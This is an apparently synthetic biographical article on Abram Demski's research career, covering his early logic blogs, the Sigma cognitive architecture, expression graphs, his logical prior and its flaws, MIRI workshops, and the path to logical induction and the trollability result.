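# Abram Demski's career: from cognitive architecture at USC to agent foundations at MIRI and after

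## What did Abram Demski work on before AI alignment?

Before turning to AI alignment, Abram Demski worked for roughly a decade on logic, probability and computer models of the mind. Alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue aims compatible with those of people. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, his best-known work is "Embedded Agency", which he wrote with Scott Garrabrant about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

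Demski studied cognitive science at Central Michigan University and was blogging about logic and AI by March 2008. By 2011 he was publishing with a research group at the University of Southern California (USC). In 2012 Xixidu, who was interviewing AI researchers for the forum LessWrong, introduced him as a doctoral student in computer science at USC. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced in its *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) that he had accepted a research fellowship. By mid-2017 MIRI counted him among four new full-time researchers. He left in 2024, described his plans in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), and continued working independently. In 2026 he joined the new Agent Foundations team at Resolution, an alignment nonprofit, as his colleague Jeremy Gillen reported in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026).

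MIRI (2017) gave its mission as ensuring that AI smarter than humans has a positive impact on the world. Much of its research was called agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how agents should reason, decide, trust and change themselves. Gillen explains its purpose by comparison with engineering, where designers can reason precisely about situations nobody has yet seen, an ability AI lacks. One branch studies logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from one's beliefs. For example, someone may know every rule of arithmetic and still not know whether a certain 200-digit number is prime. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from its certainties.

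### Machines that may be wrong

Demski's first blog, "Dragon Logic", started from a puzzle in the foundations of mathematics. First-order logic, the usual logic of "all" and "some", has a complete set of deduction rules, meaning that the rules can derive whatever follows from the axioms. The trade-off is that first-order axioms fail to pin down most of the things mathematicians talk about. In set theory, for instance, one can prove that some sets are uncountable, meaning that even an infinite list would omit some of their members. Yet Thoralf Skolem showed that if the axioms of set theory describe anything at all, they also describe a structure with only countably many members, so they do not fix what "uncountable" means. In March 2008 Demski held that the same is true of "number", "Turing machine" and "logic" itself, and that since people reason about these things anyway, they either have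 a magical faculty or are doing something other than deduction.

He thought they were guessing and correcting themselves, and he modeled this on limit computation. No program that must print one final answer can determine, for every other program, whether that program ever stops. A program that is allowed to revise its answer can do this by printing "never stops", running the program in question, and switching to "stops" if the run ends. It revises at most once, and its last answer is always correct, but someone reading "never stops" can never be sure that the answer won't change.

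Applied to logic, this gives trial-and-error predicates, which are statements that a reasoner may assert and later withdraw, as long as it eventually corrects its mistakes. No program of this kind can decide whether the answers of every other such program ever settle. That takes a more powerful machine, which in turn needs a still more powerful one above it. Demski guessed that a tall enough stack of these machines would reach every well-defined mathematical value, though he admitted the guess was wild. He concluded that an AI restricted to infallible logic could not understand mathematics, but that one with a good system of fallible reasoning could. He left open whether any decent learning algorithm would acquire such a system automatically. If so, his point would be much less useful to someone designing a mind.

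A year later he found an argument against part of this. In a note posted in the same month as *Thoughts on Guiding Inference* (2009), he observed that first-order logic can imitate any logic whose rules a computer can check. The rules of the stronger logic can be written as a first-order statement R. When someone using the stronger logic asserts X, someone using first-order logic can interpret the assertion as "R implies that X is derivable" and agree. A first-order machine can therefore indirectly prove whatever mathematicians prove by rules, so pointing to theorems can't show that it needs a richer logic. The imitation covers only proofs, so it doesn't affect what Demski said in 2008 about provisional guesses made before any proof exists.

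In his other argument from March 2008, Demski answered Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who held that intelligence is a complex system in the technical sense, meaning that nobody can derive its overall behaviour from its local rules. Loosemore concluded that researchers should build many systems and see what works, instead of deriving designs from desired properties. Demski agreed that intelligence is complex in this sense. A planning program searches because no shortcut reveals the best plan, and its designers would not need the program if they could predict the plan from the rules. But he replied that this complexity is a consequence of the logical approach and does not refute it. He conceded that a general intelligence must approximate at every step, and that good approximations, unlike exact methods, rarely follow from the statement of the problem. He therefore proposed using logic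 to define the problem (for example, which probabilities an ideal learner should start from) and to solve narrow tasks, and using experiment to build general systems.

### Relations, and reasoning about reasoning

Demski had started a second blog, "In Search of Logic", by August 2010, when he linked to it from the mailing list *One Logic*. Its recurring theme was what he called referential completeness, the idea that an intelligent machine should be able to represent any pattern a human can, since nothing can learn a pattern it cannot represent. This goal cannot be fully achieved in at least one sense, because Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem shows that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Demski conceded in *Why Relational Methods?* (2011) that he had no general answer to that problem.

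Demski held that, in practice, general intelligence needs relational methods. A propositional method looks for correlations among a fixed, finite set of variables. The variables have no inner structure, so nothing learned about one carries over to another. A relational method describes objects and the relations between them, so it can state a rule once for every object that fits. For example, the rules of chess take a few pages in first-order logic, which is relational, but would take thousands in propositional logic, because each rule has to be restated for every square and every turn.

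Demski granted that in a finite world a claim about "all" things is equivalent to a long list of claims about each one, joined by "and", but he denied that this helps a machine learn. A learner that treats each case separately needs exponentially more data, and can write down the general rule only after it has learned every instance. Programmers can build in generalisation over time, or over any other single dimension, but then a person has spotted the analogy for the machine. He thought the layered neural networks of the day were no better off, since they built ever longer propositional sentences. As evidence he cited IQ tests, where he knew of no way for computers to match people except by analogical reasoning. This evidence is weaker now that large neural networks solve such analogies without anyone building a relational language into them. They may well have learned something relational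 inside, in which case he was wrong to doubt the method, but his account of what a mind must represent would not be refuted.

In the summer of 2011, Demski worked on a different problem. Many AI programs keep an agenda, a queue of tasks ordered by priority, and he had wondered whether one very good queue could be the core of a general system. Each priority would be a quick estimate of a task's value, but estimating it well takes thought, which is also a task. If every task requires another task to estimate its priority, the queue grows without end and the system does nothing. Demski, who credited the objection to a correspondent, Russel Wallace, called this the reflection problem, the problem of a system having to represent and reason about its own reasoning. He noticed that with each fix he was tempted to make the fix itself intelligent by handing it back to the queue, and he concluded that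 the regress had to stop somewhere.

His partial remedies all set the bottom level by hand. By 10 July he favoured separating an action from reflection on it in stages, so that the system would assess the priority of general rules but not of single tasks. In September he took an example from a course on algorithms. In textbook figures, multiplying three matrices of sizes 10×100, 100×5 and 5×50 takes 7,500 elementary multiplications starting with the left pair and 75,000 starting with the right. A short calculation beforehand finds the faster order, but this saves work only because the planning is so much smaller than the job. Demski wrote that a general system has too many possible calculations of this sort to always do them first. He suggested a cruder guide to get started, which was to work first on whatever quantities are changing most.

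The reflection problem is the closest Demski's early writing comes to the later concern with agents that modify themselves, though his goal at the time was efficiency. As early as 2009, in *Thoughts on Guiding Inference*, he had wanted a system to use its good reasoning methods to search for better ones, with a proven limit on each method's running time.

This work had little to do with safety, although Demski had already heard the argument for it. He told Xixidu that he had once emailed Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, about his search for the "one true logic" that could serve as a foundation for reasoning. In a phone call no later than April 2009, Yudkowsky explained the danger of human extinction from AI and asked whether Demski would publish the correct logic if he found it. Demski said yes, which ended the prospect of working together. In the 2012 interview, he estimated the risk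 that a human-level system would destroy humanity. He reasoned that it would have to pursue long-term goals of its own (0.1), lack socialisation (0.1), find spare computing power on the internet (0.9), have a goal disastrous for people (0.5) and face no equally capable rivals (0.1). The product is 0.00045, which he raised to about 0.001 to allow for other routes. He ranked AI below global warming as a concern and did not believe anyone could solve safety before intelligence. He also distrusted his estimate, noting that multiplying together a list of reasons why the risk might be small will always make it small.

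### Sigma and the factor graph

At USC's Institute for Creative Technologies, Demski worked on Sigma, a cognitive architecture. The institute's *Cognitive Architecture* defines a cognitive architecture as a hypothesis about the fixed structures that provide a mind, natural or artificial, and how they combine with knowledge and skills to yield intelligent behaviour. Sigma was intended for virtual humans, simulated characters that perceive, converse and act. Paul Rosenbloom, who led the project, had earlier co-developed Soar, one of the longest-running architectures.

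In *The Sigma Cognitive Architecture and System* (2017), Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun set four aims for Sigma. Grand unification means covering perception, movement and emotion as well as thought. Generic cognition means giving one account of natural and artificial minds. Functional elegance means producing this variety from a few general mechanisms, and sufficient efficiency means running fast enough for real use. Rosenbloom put the required speed at about 50 milliseconds per cognitive cycle in *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures*, an interview with Luke Muehlhauser for MIRI. He also explained how the aims conflict. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a universal learner, has almost no mechanisms, while an architecture named LIDA has a great many. Sigma is near the AIXI end of this range but has more mechanisms than AIXI for the sake of speed.

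Sigma's design was based on the graphical architecture hypothesis, the idea that progress on the four aims will come from combining three decades of work on cognitive architectures with three decades of separate work on graphical models. A graphical model represents a large probability distribution as a network of small, connected pieces. Sigma uses factor graphs, which represent a function of many variables as a product of smaller functions, called factors, and link each factor to the variables it depends on.

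In a small example, two variables, A and B, are each true or false. One factor holds P(A) = 0.7, and the other holds P(B|A) = 0.9 and P(B|not A) = 0.2. To find the probability of B, the first factor sends A the message (0.7, 0.3), for true and false, and A passes it to the second factor. The second factor multiplies the message into its table, adds up over A, and sends B the result, which is 0.7×0.9 + 0.3×0.2 = 0.69 for true and 0.31 for false. If someone observes that B is true, the second factor sends (0.9, 0.2) back to A. Multiplying this by (0.7, 0.3) gives (0.63, 0.06), and rescaling the pair to sum to one raises the probability of A to about 0.91. No step needs a table of the whole distribution, which for 30 such variables would have more than a billion entries.

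The same procedure, with different numbers in the messages, covers constraint solving, error-correcting codes and much of signal processing, and Rosenbloom favored it for that breadth. When the links form many loops, the computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with a measure of how far the graph is from a tree, so large models require approximations.

### Expression graphs

Demski's own work from these years addresses that weakness. He had asked on his second blog why a learner should ever adopt a model whose answers it cannot feasibly compute. Sum-product networks, which Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2011, avoid the problem because the model is itself a series of additions and multiplications, and computing a probability takes time proportional to the model's size. In *Expression Graphs* (2015), Demski tried to combine sum-product networks with factor graphs.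 He wrote that possible inadequacies in Sigma had prompted the work.

The example above looks like this as a sum-product network. Let [A] be 1 when A is true and [not A] be 1 when it is false, and likewise for B. The network is

0.7 × [A] × (0.9 × [B] + 0.1 × [not B]) + 0.3 × [not A] × (0.2 × [B] + 0.8 × [not B]).

Setting [B] to 1, [not B] to 0 and both A switches to 1, then evaluating once, gives the probability of B, which is again 0.69. This works because everything under a given sum must mention the same variables, and the parts under a given product must share none. Demski preferred this rule for products to the weaker one that Poon and Domingos allowed. He showed that under their rule, the fast method for computing all probabilities at once can give one value twice the probability of another when the two are equally likely.

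Demski compared factor graphs to networks of constraints and sum-product networks to decision trees. Constraints are compact when many partial facts bear on one another at once, while decision trees, which split a problem into cases, are compact when the structure varies from case to case. A sum-product network can match any factor graph that permits fast exact answers, but in the worst case it is exponentially larger. Converting a small, fast sum-product network to a factor graph can produce one on which the standard exact methods take exponential time.

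His main example was grammar. A probabilistic grammar assigns probabilities to rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase and a verb phrase". For each stretch of words, the standard algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the parts for every way of dividing it, then adds the results. The computation grows with the cube of the sentence's length, so a sentence twice as long takes eight times as much. A sum-product network can represent these sums and products directly, with the same cubic growth. An earlier translation of such grammars into a Bayesian network, a relative of the factor graph, made the computation grow exponentially. This limitation mattered because the architecture was supposed to handle language with the same machinery as everything else.

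An expression graph is a sum-product network without the two restrictions, and with small functions at its ends in place of switches. It can therefore represent the factor-graph product F(A) × G(A,B) directly, although both parts depend on A. In the running example, however, summing A out of each part separately gives (0.7 + 0.3) × (0.9 + 0.2) = 1.1 for "B is true", which is too large to be a probability. To avoid this, Demski's algorithm first passes down the graph and marks every variable that several parts of a product share. On the way back up, each message keeps a separate entry for every value of a marked variable until it reaches that product. There the algorithm multiplies entry by entry before adding, which gives the correct 0.69. Sums need a simpler correction. If one part does not depend on a variable with three possible values, the algorithm counts that part three times. A second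 pass gives the probabilities of all single variables, for about twice the total work.

Messages grow large only where marked variables accumulate, so the method is fast wherever the graph is close to a sum-product network, and parsing still takes cubic time. Demski supported this mathematically but reported no experiments or timings, and he left approximate methods, which hard cases would need, to later work. The algorithms also handle only graphs of fixed size, and grammar learning was still in progress. By the standard of his 2011 post, an expression graph over a fixed set of variables is still a propositional method. He had complained on the blog that sum-product networks have this problem, since they cannot represent several instances of one kind of object or work out whether two people are cousins.

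### His share of the work, and his doctorate

The list of *Recent Publications* from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies has eight joint papers with Demski's name on them. Rosenbloom is an author of all eight, and Volkan Ustun, another member of the group, of all but the earliest:

- *Fusing symbolic and decision-theoretic problem solving + perception in a graphical cognitive architecture* (2011), by Chen, Demski, Han, Morency, Pynadath, Rafidi and Rosenbloom
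- *Learning via gradient descent in Sigma* (2013), by Rosenbloom, Demski, Han and Ustun
- *Distributed vector representations of words in the Sigma cognitive architecture* (2014), by Ustun, Rosenbloom, Sagae and Demski
- *Efficient message computation in Sigma's graphical architecture* (2014), by Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun
- *Hierarchical reasoning with distributed vector representations* (2015), by Kommers, Ustun, Demski and Rosenbloom
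- *Rethinking Sigma's graphical architecture* (2016), by Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun
- *The Sigma cognitive architecture and system* (2016 on the list, though the journal published it in January 2017), by Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun
- *Toward a neural-symbolic Sigma* (2017), by Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun

Demski is not the first author of any of the Sigma papers. Sigma's central hypothesis came from Rosenbloom, who had published alone on factor graphs as a basis for cognitive architecture since 2009. When Rosenbloom (2014) gave a tutorial, *The Sigma Cognitive Architecture/System*, he listed Demski and Ustun as also present. Author order is weak evidence of who did what, and in the 2011 paper it is alphabetical. The work that is certainly Demski's own is the two papers he wrote alone, *Expression Graphs* and a 2012 paper on a prior over logical theories. The USC Institute for Creative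 Technologies lists both under "Other", separately from the Sigma papers. The Sigma group later returned to the gap he had identified, when a 2018 paper by Joshi, Rosenbloom and Ustun brought sum-product networks into Sigma.

It is uncertain when he enrolled at USC. The 2011 joint paper is the earliest evidence that he was there. In May of that year he wrote on his blog that the semester had kept him too busy to post. In September he mentioned the algorithms course in an entry on the same page as *Why Relational Methods?*. He didn't name the university in either post, but he was probably a graduate student by the spring of 2011.

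It is also unclear whether USC ever awarded him the doctorate. In September 2016 MIRI made his fellowship conditional on "the completion of his PhD" and expected him to start in late 2016 or early 2017. He was on the staff by mid-2017, but a copy of MIRI's *Our Team* page stored in December 2024 still described him as "currently completing" the degree. That entry is poor evidence either way, because it was out of date, perhaps by years. MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) had already referred to him as a former employee. His biography at MATS mentions no degree.

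## How did his work on probabilities for mathematical statements lead to MIRI?

Demski's route to MIRI began with a question he sent to a mailing list in September 2009. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff had described a prior, a set of starting probabilities for a learner, that covers every pattern a computer can produce. It defines the probability of some data as the chance that a general-purpose computer prints that data when given random bits as its program. Short programs come up by chance more often than long ones, so simple patterns start out more probable. In *prior over assertions*, Demski (2009) asked what would happen if the beliefs were statements in logic instead of programs.

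Nobody can compute Solomonoff's probabilities exactly, but a computer can approach them from below by adding a program's share whenever that program turns out to print the data. Demski saw that this is harder with logical axioms, because they may contradict themselves and no general method can certify that they never will. The computer therefore sometimes has to subtract probability it has already added. Demski compared such axioms to a program with a "self-destruct" command that withdraws all its output. He had feared that the probabilities would never settle, but each set of axioms gains its share at most once and loses it at most once. The N shortest sets all reach their final state eventually, and the error from longer ones shrinks as N grows. This is an example of the limit computation he had described on his first blog, in which the answers eventually settle but nobody can tell when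 they have.

### The logical prior

Demski gave the idea a definite form in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), his first paper as sole author, which he presented at a conference on artificial general intelligence that December. The prior comes from a process that builds a random theory:

1. Draw a sentence at random from a simple grammar, which produces short sentences more often than long ones.
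2. Discard the sentence if it contradicts those already kept. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the resulting theory contains it. Suppose each draw has a 1/2 chance of giving A, a 1/4 chance of giving not-A, and a 1/4 chance of giving an unrelated sentence. Whichever of A and not-A comes up first rules out the other. The chance that A comes first is 1/2 + (1/4 × 1/2) + (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2) + …, which is 2/3, so A has probability 2/3 and not-A has 1/3. Logical connections between sentences change these probabilities. If the remaining quarter of the draws give "A and B" instead, drawing that sentence also rules out not-A, and the probability of A rises to 3/4.

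The resulting probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability and are consistent with every logical implication. A theorem never contradicts what the process has kept, so the process eventually adds it to the theory, and its probability is 1. If A implies B, the process can't exclude B once it has added A, so B is at least as probable as A.

No program can carry out step 2, because no program can determine in general whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's substitute draws sentences in the same way but searches for contradictions only for a limited time t, and removes the last sentence if it finds one. Each sample theory ends when A or not-A appears. The program records which one appeared and starts the next sample with a larger t. The share of samples that contain A approaches the probability of A, because undetected contradictions become increasingly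 rare while consistent samples do not. But nobody running the program can tell how close the current share is to that probability.

For logical uncertainty, the unfinished approximation matters more than its limit. The limit gives every theorem probability 1, so it describes someone who has thought forever. Until the approximation finds a proof of a statement, the statement's probability depends on how well it fits the evidence, as with any other unproved statement. Demski hoped that this could formalize the way mathematicians weigh conjectures, though he could not yet make the claim precise. He also tentatively answered his question of 2009, conjecturing that for predicting strings of bits, his prior is loosely equivalent to a variant of Solomonoff's that excludes any program whose outputs conflict. This means that reaching a conclusion from either prior takes at most a constant multiple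 of the evidence it takes from the other.

Demski admitted one clear failure: the probability of a general statement does not approach 1, no matter how many instances of it the reasoner sees.

### The July 2013 workshop

MIRI took up this failure at a workshop in Berkeley on 8–14 July 2013. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists Demski among the eight participants and gives his prior as one of the two main subjects. The other was the difficulty a self-modifying system has in trusting its own proofs.

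Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, illustrates a problem with Demski's prior. As people check more cases, the conjecture's probability rises but stops short of 1, because every confirmed case is compatible with the sentence "there is a counterexample", and the random process keeps some minimum chance of drawing that sentence. Only a proof could rule the sentence out. First-order logic cannot express that counting up from zero reaches every number in finitely many steps, so it allows a counterexample beyond all the ordinary numbers. Demski accepted this for some subjects but not for arithmetic.

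The obvious remedy is to require that the probability of every general statement approach 1 as its instances are confirmed. This is the Gaifman condition, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, and Marcus Hutter and colleagues had built a prior around it in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (2013). A mailing-list member named Laurent had opened a thread about the paper, and after the workshop Demski argued there that the condition is too strong. If a reasoner that satisfies it learns all the plain facts of arithmetic, such as 2 + 2 = 4, it becomes certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property". It also becomes certain of every true statement of the form "some number has this property", since one example proves it. The same argument then applies to statements with two quantifiers ("for every x there is a y"), using these truths in place of the plain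 facts, and then to statements with three or more. The reasoner ends up certain of every truth of arithmetic, which no program can even approximate.

Hutter replied that he meant his prior as a gold standard for induction, not as a model of uncertainty about unprovable statements. He granted that it was much worse than Solomonoff's computationally, but said that practical approximations would have to preserve the condition for the hypotheses that matter. Demski instead wanted probabilities that a program could approach and that would still reflect uncertainty about undecided mathematical statements.

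He therefore proposed requiring convergence only for the simplest general statements, called Π1 (Pi-one) statements. A Π1 statement says that every number passes a particular test that a computer can carry out. Examples include Goldbach's conjecture and the claim that a given set of axioms is consistent, which means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from them. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency. A reasoner with Demski's property would still come to believe that such axioms are consistent, and could gradually adopt stronger ones.

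Such a reasoner would also be certain of some truths about itself. Suppose the approximation's estimate for S stays above 0.7 from some step onward. Then, for some particular step n, "every estimate from step n onward is above 0.7" is a true Π1 statement. A reasoner certain of all true Π1 statements is certain of this one, and therefore also certain that such a step exists. Demski saw this as a possible step towards AI that can trust its own reasoning, one of MIRI's goals.

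During the workshop, Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, proved that the proposal has a serious drawback. If a program can approach coherent probabilities that assign 1 to every true Π1 statement, then those probabilities assign 0 to some true Π2 statement. A Π2 statement, such as "This program stops on every input", says that for every x there is a y such that the pair passes a computable test.

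Limit computation explains why such probabilities must at least come arbitrarily close to 0. A false Π2 statement has probability 0, because its negation has the form "there is an x such that for all y…", and the reasoner is certain of every truth of that form. Suppose every true Π2 statement had a probability of at least 1%. A program could then follow the estimate for any Π2 statement, printing "true" while the estimate was above 0.5% and "false" otherwise, and its answer would eventually settle on the right one. No program can do this for every Π2 statement, even if it can change its answer any finite number of times. The same argument works for any positive threshold in place of 1%. MIRI's *New report* (2014), which released the paper Sawin and Demski wrote in July 2013, gives the result in this form, as "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" for some short true Π2 statements.

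Demski thought this was a rather severe error. The purpose of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements is to be roughly right where one lacks knowledge, and giving a true statement probability 0 defeats that purpose. He found some of the zeros tolerable, since earlier work at MIRI had shown that a system reasoning about its own probabilities must make a few such mistakes, but there could be many more than those few.

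The repairs Demski considered gave up part of coherence. The usual argument for coherence is that anyone who violates it will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. This assumes that every bet is eventually settled, but a bet on an undecidable statement may never be. Without that assumption, the probabilities of X and not-X may add up to less than 1. Marcello Herreshoff, another participant, suggested an extreme version in which the random process draws only Π1 statements. This gives the property Demski wanted, but the theory may never prove or refute some more complicated statements. Demski thought this might be too limiting, but he found the general idea promising.

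### The 90 per cent objection

MIRI discussed the prior again at a December 2013 workshop, whose participant list does not include Demski. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* records an objection from Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley. If a reasoner learns only that exactly 90% of 10^100 logically unrelated statements, Q(1), Q(2) and so on, are true, it should give each one a probability of about 0.9.

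In Hahn's account, Demski's process in effect flips a fair coin for each statement it reaches, until it has settled about 2 × 10^99 of them. By then about 10^99 are false, which uses up the permitted 10%, so all the rest must be true. If the process reached the statements in random order, each would still have a probability of 0.9. But it favours short sentences, so it tends to reach Q(n) early when n has a short description, and the probability of Q(n) then stays near 0.5. This applies to small numbers and to enormous ones that a short formula can define.

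For example, let q say that exactly one of the statements a, b and c is true, and suppose the process settles a first, then q, then b and c, flipping a fair coin wherever logic leaves a choice. It accepts q in half of the theories where a is true and half of those where a is false. Among the theories that contain q, a is therefore true half the time, and b and c are each true a quarter of the time. All three should get 1/3, because they differ only in the order in which they were settled.

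Demski was not convinced at first. In an online discussion of the workshop, he replied that learning the 90% figure also raises the probability of simple theories that would produce it, such as "Q holds for every number not divisible by 10", and that such theories connect the cases. This is a fair answer when a simple rule produces the figure, but it helps much less with the digits of pi. About a tenth of the digits computed so far are 7s, and there is no known quick rule for which ones. Someone who cannot compute a remote digit should still assign a 10% probability to its being a 7.

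Hahn credited the prior with two other properties the workshop wanted. Its probabilities settle as the reasoner takes more sentences into account, and any sentence of length n that cannot be logically refuted gets a probability of at least 2^−n. He listed several ideas for fixing the failure on statistics, including new symbols that would let the language refer to its own sampling weights, but the workshop finished none of them.

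### Los Angeles, and the papers with Garrabrant

That same month, Scott Garrabrant of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Demski about a rival scheme. The scheme was to repeatedly find sentences whose probabilities should sum to one but don't, and to shift those probabilities. Garrabrant recalls in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that he knew Demski only as a smart person from the local LessWrong meetup, and that Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem. Demski told him that the scheme was either wrong or equivalent to Demski's own prior. Garrabrant later wrote that Demski had been right and had the better proposal.

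Their meeting led the two to start the first MIRIx, a local group for work on MIRI's problems, in April 2014. They dropped Garrabrant's scheme after noticing that learning "A implies B" could sharply lower the probability of B. Ordinary conditioning can never lower it, because the implication is true whenever B is. In August they visited MIRI to discuss logical uncertainty with its researchers, and they talked about why a distant digit of pi should have a one-in-ten chance of being 0.

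Garrabrant then set the Los Angeles group a new problem, which he called the Benford test. In many collections of numbers, about 30.1% begin with the digit 1, a pattern called Benford's law. The test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that starts with 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. The next number is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and probably no one will ever learn its first digit. A program passes if, within a time limit, it assigns "the nth number begins with 1" a probability that approaches 0.301 as n grows. A programmer could write 0.301 into the program, so the general version of the test requires the right frequency for every sequence of statements whose truth values no fast program can distinguish from flips of a biased coin.

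The group failed for months, until Garrabrant found a clumsy solution in March 2015. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) presented it. Demski, affiliated with both USC and MIRI, was one of the paper's six authors. A revised version appeared at a conference in 2016. The algorithm assigns a probability to a statement by finding the right class of similar statements. For each of many candidate probabilities, it considers every short program that picks out a set containing the statement, and looks for another short program that narrows the set until the share of truths among the cases already settled matches the candidate. It then outputs the candidate for which this search works best. The algorithm passes the original test if the first digits of those giant numbers contain no pattern a fast program could exploit, which is plausible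 but unproved.

This dealt with the kind of statistical reasoning that Christiano had found missing, but it gave up what the logical prior did well. When the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, it was unclear whether the algorithm's answers would converge. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether any program could both pass the general test and converge to coherent probabilities.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016), again with Demski as an author, approached the problem through logic. Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement, because a program can satisfy it while giving a theorem any probability until it finds the proof. Suppose that a slow program prints either 0 or 1 for each input n. Before running the program, a good reasoner should notice that "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" exclude each other, and keep their probabilities from adding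 up to more than 1. Inductive coherence requires reasoners to respect such patterns in general. If a fast program can list triples of statements in which exactly one statement is provably true, then the sum of the probabilities in each triple must approach 1 as the list goes on, however long the proofs are.

A modified version of Demski's prior meets this standard. The process draws random programs instead of single sentences. Each program prints a list of sentences, possibly an endless one, and the process keeps the whole list if it is consistent with what it has already accepted. If some short program prints an endless series of theorems, the process will almost certainly draw it eventually and then accept every theorem in the series at once, including those whose proofs are still far out of reach. The original version had to draw each theorem separately. But the new version isn't guaranteed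 to assign a 10% probability to a remote digit of pi being a 7.

*Inductive Coherence* came out in April 2016. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* presented it alongside a newer algorithm for frequencies by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. MIRI could now solve each subproblem separately, and said the remaining task was to find a single method for both.

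### Logical induction

By Garrabrant's dates, he had found the key to that task two months earlier, while walking to work, and his colleagues had not yet decided whether to make it public. Both failures would let a gambler get rich if each probability were the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. If a reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents, a gambler who sells a share for every n makes about 40 cents on each, on average. If the reasoner prices "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" at 60 cents each, the gambler sells both for $1.20 and never owes more than a dollar.

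*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a definition. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a fast program can produce makes unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount. The paper also gave an algorithm that produces such prices. For any one trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single one and sets each day's prices so that this combined trader would not trade.

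The result was a reasoner that converges to coherent probabilities, as Demski's prior does, but also has sensible beliefs before it converges. It recognizes logical relations before it can prove them, and it gives each possible value of the remote digit of pi a probability of 10%. It also learns to predict its own beliefs and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Demski's prior had none of these guarantees at finite times, and all of them now followed from one condition about betting. The algorithm is impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and the proofs give only poor bounds on how long the good behaviour takes to appear.

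Demski was not among the five people who wrote "Logical Induction," but the paper uses the framework of his 2012 paper and credits it with the first formal statement of one requirement, that every consistent set of axioms a computer can list should have some probability above zero. "Logical Induction" also cites his report with Sawin to explain why its algorithm does not become certain of a general statement as the instances accumulate. No program can approach probabilities that do this while remaining open-minded and even weakly coherent. Logical induction removed the flaw that Christiano had pointed out, but the one that Demski had admitted in 2012 turned out to be unavoidable under those conditions.

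### The fellowship

Demski had kept attending MIRI's workshops while he was at USC. In June 2015 he went to one on Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can reason about a successor more capable than itself. MIRI announced his fellowship, pending his PhD, in September 2016, the month *Logical Induction* appeared. The list for a workshop that November still shows his affiliation as USC.

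The date Demski joined MIRI is uncertain. MIRI lists him as one of its researchers at a workshop in April 2017, but the same ten names and affiliations appear for a different workshop in November, so the entry may be a copying error. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) is firmer evidence that he had started by July. The other recruits were Sam Eisenstat; Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*; and Herreshoff, who had tried to repair Demski's prior in 2013.

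## What did he do on MIRI's research staff, and with whom?

Demski was on MIRI's research staff from 2017 to early 2024, where he worked most closely with Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. Garrabrant had a doctorate in mathematics and was the main author of *Logical Induction*. MIRI (2017) credited Garrabrant with sorting its agent foundations work into four groups of problems, which a year later became the four parts of "Embedded Agency".

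Eisenstat had studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo, done research in mathematical logic, and worked at Google on building deep learning models automatically. MIRI announced his hiring together with Marcello Herreshoff's. It said Eisenstat was especially interested in analogies between theories of logical uncertainty and Bayesian reasoning, in which a reasoner revises its prior by ruling out possibilities. Herreshoff, also from Google, had been collaborating with MIRI since its first research workshop. According to MIRI, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen arrived in June 2017, on leave from a doctoral programme in logic at Berkeley. Two established researchers, Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor, left at about the same time, and MIRI said its research priorities had shifted somewhat with the change in staff.

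### Trolling a mathematician

The work with Eisenstat started from a defect that Demski had found by May 2016, before he joined the staff. Suppose a program can compute a reasoner's probabilities, and the reasoner makes an ordinary Bayesian update whenever someone shows it a proof. Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who chooses which theorems to prove can push the reasoner's confidence in an undecided statement up and down at will, without saying anything false.

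The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, begins with the undecided statement, X, at a probability of 50%.

1. The troll looks for a theorem T that the reasoner would consider at most 50% likely if it assumed X. There is always one. Otherwise the test "is this more than 50% likely, given X?" would answer yes for every theorem and no for every refutable statement, and no program can separate those two groups.
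2. The troll proves "X implies T". This is true because T is a theorem.
3. The reasoner discards every possibility in which X is true and T is false. Those possibilities held at least half of X's probability and none of the probability of not-X, so the odds on X fall from 1:1 to 1:2 or lower.
4. The troll repeats this with another theorem. After ten rounds the odds are at most 1:1,024, or about 0.1%.

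To raise the probability of X again, the troll picks a refutable statement C that the reasoner would consider at least 50% likely if X were false, and proves "C implies X". The proof removes at least half of the probability of not-X.

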